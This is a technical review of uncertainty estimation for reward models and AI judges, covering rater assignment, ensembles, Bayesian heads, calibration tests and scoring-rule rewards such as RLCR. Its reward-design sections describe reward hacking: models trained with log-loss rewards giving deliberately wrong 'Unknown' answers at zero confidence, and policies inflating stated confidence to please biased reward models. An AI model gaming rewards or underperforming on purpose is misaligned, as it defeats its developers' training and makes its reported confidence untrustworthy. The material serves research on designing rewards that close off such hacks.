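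The way raters are assigned can change the variance that this method treats as the model's ignorance. Suppose programmers prefer A with probability 0.9, everyone else prefers it with probability 0.5, and half of all raters are programmers. If two raters are drawn at random, the chance that both prefer A is 0.7² = 0.49, and the implied variance is zero. If the developer instead gives each pair to two raters from the same group, chosen by a coin toss, the chance rises to 0.53. The model then learns to report a variance of 0.04 even though its estimate of the population's preference is exact. If each panel has one rater from each group, the chance is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the implied variance is −0.04. Balanced panels are good practice for estimating a share, but they make this method give the wrong variance unless the model also receives each rater's group.

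Discarding disputed pairs, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2-Preference, is worse. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the first response in every pair, each pair has two votes, and the developer keeps only the pairs where the two agree. Both votes favour the first response in 84% of the remaining pairs and the second response in the other 16%. A model trained on these votes will predict that raters always agree, so it will report all the real disagreement as its own ignorance of which response they prefer. A developer who wants to use paired labels should therefore keep the raw votes and assign raters at random.

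Repeated labels are easier to collect from an AI judge. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a developer who trains a small model to imitate a larger one can ask the larger model for as many labels as needed. If the judge samples its answers, repeated calls are independent draws. The resulting variance describes the reward model's ignorance of the judge's opinion, which may differ from people's.

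Collecting two votes per pair also halves the number of pairs that a fixed voting budget can cover. A compromise is to collect second votes only for a random subset of pairs and use them to train or correct the second-order output.

### Ignorance inferred from the fitting procedure

Most developers have one vote per pair and infer what the model does not know from something other than the loss. They estimate how much the scores could vary among models that fit the same data about equally well. Bayesian inference does this explicitly, with a prior over the model's parameters. For a single pair with its own score difference, the table shows the approximate posterior standard deviation of that difference when 70% of votes favour A and the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero.

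| Votes on the pair | Prior standard deviation of 1 | Prior standard deviation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Unlike with the evidential losses, the uncertainty from this approach shrinks as votes accumulate. The prior hardly matters when there are many votes, but it determines the uncertainty when votes are missing, which is when a developer most needs that number. The uncertainty is therefore honest only relative to the prior, and checking whether the prior was reasonable requires comparisons on unfamiliar subjects.

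*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four approximations for language reward models. Each gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u.

- An ensemble of small heads puts 20 small neural networks on top of one frozen language model. The score is their average and u is their standard deviation. An optional penalty keeps each head near its random starting point, so that the heads remain different.
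- An ensemble of adapters trains eight sets of low-rank updates, which are compact changes to all the language model's layers, each with its own output.
- The dropout method uses a policy trained directly on comparisons, and takes as its score how much more likely the policy is to write the response than the reference model. Switching off random parts of the last internal representation, 20 times over, produces 20 scores.
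- The Bayesian linear head scores a response with a weighted sum of the frozen model's features. A normal approximation around the best weights gives u by a formula, without any sampling.

The ensembles need one precaution, because under the Bradley-Terry loss each member can settle on its own arbitrary constant. Suppose one member scores A and B at 1.85 and 1, and another scores them at 101.85 and 101. Both report the same preference probability, 0.7, but the standard deviation of each score is 71. *RewardUQ* describes this as a step that people often overlook, and adds a penalty proportional to

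(r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

for each member, which pulls the two scores towards 0.425 and −0.425. The disagreement then vanishes, as it should. The penalty also pulls a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones towards the same centre, so it has to be weak. In the search for the best settings, the head ensembles on three of the ten base models did better without it. A cleaner solution for comparisons is to compute the standard deviation of the score difference across members, because the constants cancel.

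The Bayesian linear head has a similar weakness. It learns only about features that differ between the two responses in a comparison. A feature that both responses always share keeps its full prior variance, which adds to the uncertainty of every score. The standard formula also weights each training comparison by the slope of the sigmoid, which is at most 0.25. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting these weights, an approximation that reduces the compute needed to add new comparisons. Each comparison then counts at least four times as much as it should, so for features that the data cover well, the reported standard deviation is at most half the value from the full formula.

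*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the computation needed to get a posterior for a whole network. The method restricts the parameters to a space with few dimensions, keeps a normal distribution over positions in that space, and updates it after every comparison with an extended Kalman filter. Drawing another reward model from the distribution then takes little computation. In simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat four other Bayesian approaches on calibration and on the number of comparisons it needed, and it ran much faster. It is an open question whether these results carry over to language reward models. The developer also has to set the filter's noise levels in advance, and these affect how fast the uncertainty shrinks.

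### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* trained the four methods on three public preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench. The base models were general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter ensemble and the dropout method take a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

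Each method gives a response a range from r − βu to r + βu. The highest plausible preference probability for A over B combines the top of A's range with the bottom of B's:

σ((r(A) + βu(A)) − (r(B) − βu(B)))

The lowest combines the other two ends. The developer sets β by hand, so the widths depend partly on that choice. β was 2 for the head ensemble and the dropout method and 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

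The calibration measure for these bounds sorts comparisons into bins by their upper bound, and counts an error only if raters preferred the first response more often than the bin's average upper bound. Lower bounds work the same way. A model that always reports a range from 0 to 1 therefore has no error. Like the ordinary calibration error, the measure averages over unlike pairs, so an upper bound that is too low for half the pairs in a bin can go uncounted if raters prefer the first response rarely enough in the other half. With one label per pair, no test can detect this within a bin.

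A second measure discourages wide ranges. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses do not overlap. With w for accuracy, the ranking score is

(confident and right) / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

where the numerators are shares of all comparisons. The next table applies it to four imaginary models that are all 80% accurate.

| Reported uncertainty | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Ranking score |
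|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Moderately informative | 50% | 25% | 0.34 |
| More informative | 75% | 25% | 0.58 |
| Ranges always overlap | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A model that reports no uncertainty scores higher than one whose uncertainty is moderately informative. *RewardUQ* limits this problem when choosing each method's settings by first requiring calibration errors on validation data to be below 0.05 for the probabilities and 0.01 for the bounds. The final comparison ranks methods by the score alone, so a high rank partly reflects accuracy.

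The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on the smallest dataset. The base model mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork reward model instead of a general language model raised both accuracy and the share of predictions that were confident and right. The two methods that keep the language model frozen gained most, since they depend entirely on its features. When they started from a general model, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and the dropout method, which can change the features. Most earlier work on uncertain reward models started from general models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that much of it could have done better with a different base model.

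Increasing model size had diminishing returns. Larger models were more accurate but remained confident in too many of their errors. Smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident about the rest.

Calibration errors generally stayed below 0.10 for the probabilities and 0.04 for the bounds. The main exception was the head ensemble on the general 32-billion-parameter model, where the bound error rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting. Low bound errors elsewhere are only mildly reassuring, since wide ranges easily produce them.

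*RewardUQ* left out policy training to judge the uncertainty estimates without the noise that reinforcement learning adds, so its rankings cannot show which method would best protect a policy from reward hacking. A policy in training also produces responses unlike those in RewardBench, and the prior, the random starting points and the hand-set β affect the uncertainty estimates most on such responses.

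## Judges that state their own confidence: scoring rules used as rewards

Some reward models are language models that read two responses, write out their reasoning and finish with a verdict. Such a judge can also state its confidence, for example that it is 70% confident A is better. It writes this number as ordinary text, and developers can train the judge with reinforcement learning. In one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the judge writes several outputs for the same input, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. A proper loss with its sign reversed can serve as the reward.

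The usual reward is 1 if the judge's verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. *S2J* (2025), a study of judges of this kind, describes the reward behind two earlier models, RM-R1 and RRM, in these terms. Like a loss that counts only wrong predictions, this reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so training gives the judge no reason to state it truthfully. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that training on such rewards optimises models to predict the majority label.

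### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Most work on rewarding stated confidence concerns models that answer questions with checkable answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

A correct answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

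p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so a truthful confidence gives the highest expected reward. That reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

The reward needs the correctness term because, under the Brier loss alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence. The average loss for a truthful report is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

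Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence. The table also includes a second language model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were correct.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
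|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model stated 100% confidence every time. RLCR reduced the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Stating 62% confidence for every question would have given 0.24, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

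On mathematics problems, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.9%. RLCR has the advantage of needing only one model, but the separate confidence model was equally well calibrated on these problems and better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR.

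RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward matters more than the prompt. Removing the analysis raised the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding it to the model trained on correctness alone lowered that model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward on other factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly, and the share of errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

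The improvement carries over only partly to unfamiliar questions. A calibration error of 0.21 is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

### Rewards that make deliberate errors pay

Replacing the Brier loss with the log loss breaks the method, although both are strictly proper. With a truthful confidence, the expected reward becomes

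p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the expected reward for reporting that confidence truthfully is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model can get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The table gives the expected reward for truthful reports under three reward functions.

| Chance of being correct | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | Correctness minus log loss |
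|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

An honest attempt earns a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer only when its chance of being correct is above 50% with the doubled Brier loss, or above about 65% with the log loss.

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Truthful confidence must maximise the expected reward, f must never fall as q rises, and g must never rise. A correct answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. It then earns at least as much at every confidence. This rewards accuracy, because a small increase in the chance of being correct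 raises the expected reward by f − g times that increase. The log reward fails the last condition. At a stated confidence of 10%, a correct answer earns 1 + log 0.1 = −1.30, while a wrong one earns log 0.9 = −0.11.

A recently published reward that optimises how well confidence ranks answers for selective use is improper, as is the penalty on absolute error described earlier. Other methods use the Brier loss or a clipped log loss alone, which makes truthful confidence optimal but gives no incentive to answer correctly. Using correctness minus the Brier loss as the reward gives an incentive both to answer correctly and to report confidence truthfully.

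Rewards built by averaging over thresholds, as the Brier loss is, also keep both incentives. For a threshold t, a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and not answering scores 0. A model that answers at every threshold below its stated confidence q then averages q − q²/2 when it is correct and −q²/2 when it is wrong, exactly half the RLCR reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derived the RLCR reward this way. Tan and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight than others also keeps both incentives.

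They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several of these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and on the easy part of DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Reward | When an honest attempt beats a deliberate error | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Always | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
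| Brier loss alone | Only if certain to be correct, and then a tie | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | Always | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | Chance above 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | Chance above 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 times the log loss | Chance above about 1% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

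The failures closely match the theory. Under the two hackable combined rewards, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, and some models ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The full log penalty did almost no harm on ordinary HotpotQA, where the model answered about 65% of questions correctly, so a developer who tests a reward on easy questions could miss the problem. Multiplying the log penalty by 0.19 removed the problem in these experiments. In theory, a deliberate error still slightly increases the reward when an answer is almost certain to be wrong, and Tan and colleagues suggest also keeping the stated confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5% to prevent this.

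Rewards with both incentives can still differ in how they penalise errors. The Brier loss penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of q for a correct answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, so a model that can't be exact does better to err on the low side. In the experiments, models trained with rewards of this kind were generally less overconfident. However, accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1% with this reward, compared with 53.1% from rewarding correctness alone. The reward satisfies every condition in the theory, so meeting those conditions does not guarantee that training will find the optimum.

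### Separate credit for the answer and the confidence

GRPO normally computes one number for each output, its reward minus the group's average, and applies it to every token. The tokens that state the confidence therefore also receive credit or blame for the answer. Suppose a model writes four outputs for one question. The table gives their RLCR rewards, the shared credit, and the credit that the answer and the confidence would each receive if they were credited separately.

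| Output | RLCR reward | Shared credit | Answer's own credit | Confidence's own credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, states 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.90 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| Correct, states 0.1 | 0.19 | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.40 |
| Wrong, states 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Wrong, states 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Shared credit encourages a badly chosen confidence in the second row because the answer was correct, and discourages a well-chosen one in the third row because the answer was wrong. These errors cancel over enough samples, but they slow down confidence training.

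The separate credits in the table come from the method in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026). Answer tokens receive credit only for correctness. Confidence tokens receive credit for the Brier loss, measured against the average for outputs in the group with the same outcome. On a 3-billion-parameter model, this method cut calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.059 with RLCR to 0.030, while accuracy fell from 68.7% to 67.9%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were about equal on familiar problems, and RLCR was better calibrated on much harder competition problems.

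Separate credit also makes the log loss usable. When Pavlenko and colleagues used it in a single reward, training often produced a model that refused to answer and stated very low confidence. With separate credit, the penalty never reaches the answer's tokens, so a deliberate error gains nothing. The model reached 76.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03, although it needed more training than with the Brier loss. The method works less well when one outcome is rare. If only one output in a group is correct, its confidence is compared only with itself and receives no credit.

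Long answers make the problem worse, because each contains many claims with different chances of being true. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found that a joint reward for factual accuracy and calibration led models to state high confidence in every claim. Two sampled answers make different claims, so most of the difference between their rewards is unrelated to how well the model chose its confidence. Liu and Wang therefore train on pairs of answers with the same claims, one with the original confidence figures and one with corrected figures. A later stage improves the claims without giving credit to the confidence tokens.

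The procedure protects the confidence from the factuality reward, but it doesn't reliably produce accurate probabilities. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% in the original model to 65.9%. The calibration error there rose from 0.124 to 0.438 in the earlier stages, and training on the corrected pairs then cut it to 0.195, still above its starting value. On a broader set of factual questions, the paired training left the calibration error almost unchanged but improved the ranking of true claims above false ones.

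### Reward models that favour confident wording

When no answer key exists, an ordinary reward model may score the stated confidence along with the response. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench and adding a line to each response with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward model ArmoRM gave the better response a higher reward with high confidence than with low confidence in 97% of cases, and did the same for the worse response in 87%. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM preferred the worse response in 8% of pairs. This rose to 59% when the worse response had high confidence and the better one had low confidence.

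If a reward model favors high stated confidence, a policy trained on it can raise its score by stating high confidence no matter what it has written. A judge could do the same if the developer used that reward model to score its written verdicts.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same response with different confidence scores, so that it prefers high confidence on responses raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. In one reward model, this cut the preference for high confidence on rejected responses from 94% to 38%, but it also cut the preference on chosen responses, which the training was meant to preserve, from 97% to 64%.

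The second correction leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the response to get r, and compares r with a running average r̄. With the confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy receives

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

High confidence now raises the reward when the response scores above average and lowers it when the response scores below. But the formula is linear in s, so the best report is always 0 or 1, and the reward is improper for the same reason as absolute error. If a response has a 70% chance of scoring one point above average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating 100%.

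Both corrections still reduced overconfidence. When an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems, its calibration error was 0.257 after ordinary training, 0.191 with the first correction and 0.155 with the second. Accuracy rose from 73.9% to 77.0% and 76.4%, respectively. However, the chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose only from 52% to 55% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from random confidence scores. When the same model had to answer without reasoning, it was correct about 11% of the time, and its calibration error stayed above 0.8 with either correction. Both methods remove part of a harmful bias, but neither rewards the model for stating a truthful probability.

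### When the correct verdict is a rater's opinion

*Judging with Confidence* tested scoring rules on judges of open-ended responses. The judge states a number p, the probability that a rater prefers the second response, and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if one rater prefers that response and 0 otherwise. This reward needs no correctness term because the judge cannot change a vote that a rater has already cast, whereas a model that answers questions can make its outcome predictable by choosing a bad answer. The log loss is safe here for the same reason.

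The experiment compared one vote on each of 50,000 pairs with ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs. With ten votes per pair, the judges learned to copy the share of votes. The table shows each judge's mean squared error against the share in ten new votes, and how often it agreed with the majority.

| Training | Gemma 2, 9 billion: squared error | Gemma 2: agreement | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion: squared error | Qwen 2.5: agreement |
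|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with written reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.157 | 72.4% |
| Copying shares of ten votes | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Brier reward, single votes | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |
| Log reward, single votes | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.119 | 82.4% |

Single votes were therefore enough to train a useful probability, and spreading the votes over more pairs helped. But the remaining errors were large. Noise in a share of ten votes can add at most 0.025 to the squared error, so even the best judge was typically off by at least 23 percentage points. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cast every vote while playing randomly chosen personas, and people may disagree in less predictable ways. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) comes closer to human disagreement by rewarding a model for matching the distribution of labels from several annotators, but its task is to classify items, not to compare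 open-ended responses.

Judges that state a verdict and a separate confidence can be trained with the RLCR reward, using a rater's vote as the correct answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A. Choosing A and stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while choosing B and stating 40% earns 0.16. With the log penalty, the two rewards are −0.07 and −0.27, so A is still the better verdict. But an unreadable verdict with zero confidence would earn 0 if it counted as wrong, which is more than either log-penalty reward. In comparisons, the judge avoiding a choice is therefore a greater danger than it deliberately picking the wrong side. *Judging with Confidence* gives unreadable outputs the lowest possible reward. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) loses 8 points for an unreadable verdict, and no readable one can score below −6.

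Standard GRPO divides each output's credit by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which matters more when a judge is trained on votes than on answer keys. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, and a judge writes two outputs that give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. Both are equally far from 0.7, so training should favour neither. The output with 0.8 has a Brier loss 0.12 lower than the other if the vote goes to A, and 0.28 higher if it goes to B. These differences cancel on average, because 0.7 × 0.12 equals 0.3 × 0.28. The division makes them the same size, so the more frequent votes for A outweigh the votes for B, and the probability drifts towards 1, as it would under absolute error. Pavlenko and colleagues and Tan and colleagues leave out this division, and anyone who trains a judge on single votes should do the same.

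The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* is also trained without this division, because dividing would amplify small differences in what the paper calls calibration. The calibration term penalises the distance between the judge's scores and the labels, so it trains the scores and not a confidence. The term is useful because in 78% of groups all outputs chose the same side, and a reward for the correct side alone would teach the judge nothing from those groups. The penalty is a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so the best score lies between the mean and the median. If seven raters in ten give a response a 5 and three give it a 1, the mean is 3.8 and the median is 5. The best score would be about 4.6 under the penalty the paper uses for individual scores.

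Even with the right reward and training method, a judge trained on raters' votes reports how likely a rater is to agree with it. A stated confidence of 70% may therefore reflect disagreement among raters as well as the model's own ignorance, whereas with an answer key it would reflect only the ignorance. Suppose response A is correct and response B contains a subtle error. Three in ten raters miss the error and prefer B. A judge that has found the error and is practically certain that A is correct receives an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, but only 0.41 if it states 99%.

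## Testing a reported uncertainty and correcting it after training

A test has to use the kind of label that the reported uncertainty describes. Testing a preference probability requires individual raters' votes on pairs the model has not trained on. Testing a variance requires ratings of single responses, and testing reported ignorance requires repeated votes on the same pair. An honest report of raters' preferences will look wrong if it is tested against majority votes or an answer key.

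### Preference probabilities

The first test is the expected calibration error on held-out votes. Each pair has to appear in both orders, the second time with the prediction and the vote reversed, because many datasets always list the preferred response first, which makes every label 1. Suppose a model gives its favoured response a probability of 0.7 in ten pairs, and raters agree in seven. If the preferred response is always listed first, the model's probability for the first response is 0.7 in seven pairs and 0.3 in three. The calibration error is then 0.42, although the model is perfectly calibrated. With both orders, the error is zero. *RewardUQ* tests its models this way. Zhou and Biyik used a dataset with a fixed order, and their reliability diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities.

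The developer should also compute the Brier score, because calibration alone does not show whether predictions are informative. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, notes that the score is the sum of two parts. The first is the average squared gap between prediction and observed frequency. The second, called refinement, is the average of f(1 − f), where f is the observed frequency in a bin. The table applies this to the report's opening example, a made-up test of 100 comparisons with bins at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.

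| Model | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the made-up test | 0.008 | 0.234 | 0.241 |
| Model that always reports 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Listing each pair in both orders makes exactly half the labels 1, so a model that always reports 0.5 has no calibration error, regardless of what the raters prefer. Its refinement is 0.25, the worst possible value.

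Chance also produces some calibration error. On a test with these three bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.06, so the 0.065 in the made-up test is hardly evidence of overconfidence. With 10,000 pairs, the average would be about 0.006. The developer can estimate the error expected from chance on a particular test by repeatedly drawing artificial votes from the model's own probabilities and averaging the resulting calibration errors.

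The last step is to repeat the test within groups, such as subjects, languages, or pairs with a large difference in length. Pairs that raters disagree on should be a separate group, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the scores of language models, reward models and AI judges followed average human ratings much less closely on examples where annotators disagreed.

### Variances

For a rating y, a reported mean m and a reported variance v, the scaled squared error (y − m)² / v should average 1 on new ratings. An average above 1 means the reported variances are too small.

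Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, asks for this average to hold over the whole test set, at every level of reported variance, and for every kind of input. Suppose a test set has two equal-sized groups of responses, with true variances of 1 and 4, and the model's means are correct. The table compares four ways of reporting the variances.

| Reported variances | Average squared error / average variance | Scaled squared error, overall | First group | Second group | Gaussian likelihood loss |
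|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (honest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 4 and 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The constant report of 2.5 passes both overall tests but fails in each group. Sorting by reported variance also misses the problem, because every response has the same reported variance. The reversed report in the third row passes the comparison of averages because that test ignores which variance belongs to which response. When Pernot shuffled the correct uncertainties in an artificial dataset, the ratio of averages was still 0.98, but the scaled squared error was 53.8.

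A common summary has the same weakness. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) sort predictions into bins by reported variance. For each bin, they compute the gap between the root mean squared error and the root mean reported variance, as a fraction of the root mean reported variance, and then average over the bins. A constant report can score a perfect zero, so they recommend also measuring how much the reported standard deviations vary. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) notes that the same formula works when the bins are based on an input feature. With the two groups as bins, the constant report's error is 0.32.

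Text has no single feature to sort by, so a developer has to choose how to group it, such as by subject, language, response length or source of the prompt. Pernot suggests sorting by the predicted value instead but warns that this can produce misleading patterns. Each group also needs enough ratings. If errors are roughly normal, the average scaled squared error is typically off by 0.2 in a group of 50 and by 0.08 in a group of 333, the size of Pernot's bins.

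### Two raters on the same response

The scaled squared error cannot separate disagreement among raters from errors in the model's mean. Two independent ratings of the same response can, because half their squared difference averages the raters' variance, whatever the model reports. They also measure the model's error directly. If μ is the true mean of the ratings, then

(y₁ − m)(y₂ − m) averages (m − μ)²

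Suppose a model reports a variance of 2.5 for a group of responses, and its squared error on them also averages 2.5. The reported variance is then a good forecast of how far a new rating will fall from the model's score. But if half the squared difference between two raters averages 1, and the product of their ratings' differences from the score averages 1.5, the reported variance greatly overstates how much people disagree.

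To estimate the average variance from k ratings per response, the developer adds up the squared deviations from each response's own average and divides by n(k − 1), where n is the number of responses. *We need to talk about reliability*, a guide to repeated measurements, gives this formula. *Variance components affecting the repeatability of the alternating cover test*, a study of eye examinations, instead takes half the variance of the difference between the first and second measurements, which removes any constant gap between them. This variant is unsuitable here if the first column always holds the harsher rater's marks, because it would remove a lasting difference between raters that is part of their disagreement. With either formula, about 200 responses with two ratings each are enough to estimate the average variance to within roughly 10%.

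When only summary statistics are available, a rougher check is to compare the model's average reported variance with the rater variance. The rater variance is the total variance of the ratings multiplied by one minus their reliability, the share of variance that raters have in common. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.26 for coherence. By this estimate, disagreement makes up about 38% of the variance in helpfulness ratings and 74% in coherence ratings. A model whose average reported variance is far below these shares of the total is overconfident about individual ratings.

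### The order of uncertain and certain cases

Some uses require only that the reported uncertainty rank cases in the right order. Pernot describes a test for this, called a confidence curve, in which the developer removes the cases with the highest reported uncertainty a few at a time and checks that the error on the rest keeps falling. Like Lou and colleagues' variance-threshold test, it checks the order of the variances but not their size.

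Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a version of this test in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset of ratings, their reward model had a mean squared error of 0.387 on the half of responses it was most certain about, while a baseline that doesn't report uncertainty had an error of 0.611 on a random half. They describe the gains as better calibration, but their main comparison measures only the errors on the most confident half, which depend on how well the model orders responses by uncertainty and how accurate its scores are.

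Another test compares the reported spread with the spread of human ratings. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) did this for language models that spread probability over several possible marks. On 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses, the correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) had more success with a reward model that generates samples of scores. The samples fell into separate clusters more often when the human ratings were polarised. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* explains that such correlations miss errors in both scale and direction. For example, if 20% of annotators give a positive label and the model predicts 80%, both variances are 0.16, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error in direction.

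### Ignorance

A model's reported ignorance about a subject should shrink as it trains on more data about that subject. To test this, a developer can remove one subject, such as contract law, from the training data and train versions of the model with 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons about it. The reported uncertainty on new contract law prompts should fall at each step. Adding the same number of comparisons about cooking should change it much less. An evidential loss with a fixed penalty fails this test because the report that minimizes the loss depends on the penalty, not on the number of comparisons.

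Reported ignorance should also rise on unfamiliar prompts, but a rise alone is weak evidence that the report is honest. A model that reported the number of foreign words in a prompt as its uncertainty would pass this test. Raters may also disagree more on unfamiliar prompts, in which case an honest report of disagreement would rise too. The developer therefore needs to check whether the reported uncertainty matches the model's actual error.

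Two independent votes on the same pair measure that error. Let each vote be 1 for response A and 0 for response B, let p̂ be the reported probability, and let p be the true one. Then

(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) averages (p − p̂)²

The test counts a vote for response A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, subtracts the model's predicted probability of a vote for A, p̂, from each of two raters' votes, and multiplies the results. With p̂ = 0.7, the product is 0.09 if both raters prefer A, −0.21 if they split, and 0.49 if both prefer B. If the true probability, p, is also 0.7, the product averages zero however much the raters disagree. If p is 0.5 for half of the pairs with this prediction and 0.9 for the rest, the product averages 0.04, which is the variance an honest model should report for its estimate of p. With about 500 pairs, the typical error in this average is 0.01. The developer should compare the average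 with the reported variance separately for familiar and unfamiliar prompts. For an ensemble, the developer must first convert each member's score difference to a probability. The test works only if the developer assigned raters at random and kept the split votes.

### Rescaling

Temperature scaling corrects probabilities by dividing every score difference by one number, T, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out votes. If a test with 10,000 pairs gave the same shares as the made-up test with 100, the best T would be almost exactly 2.

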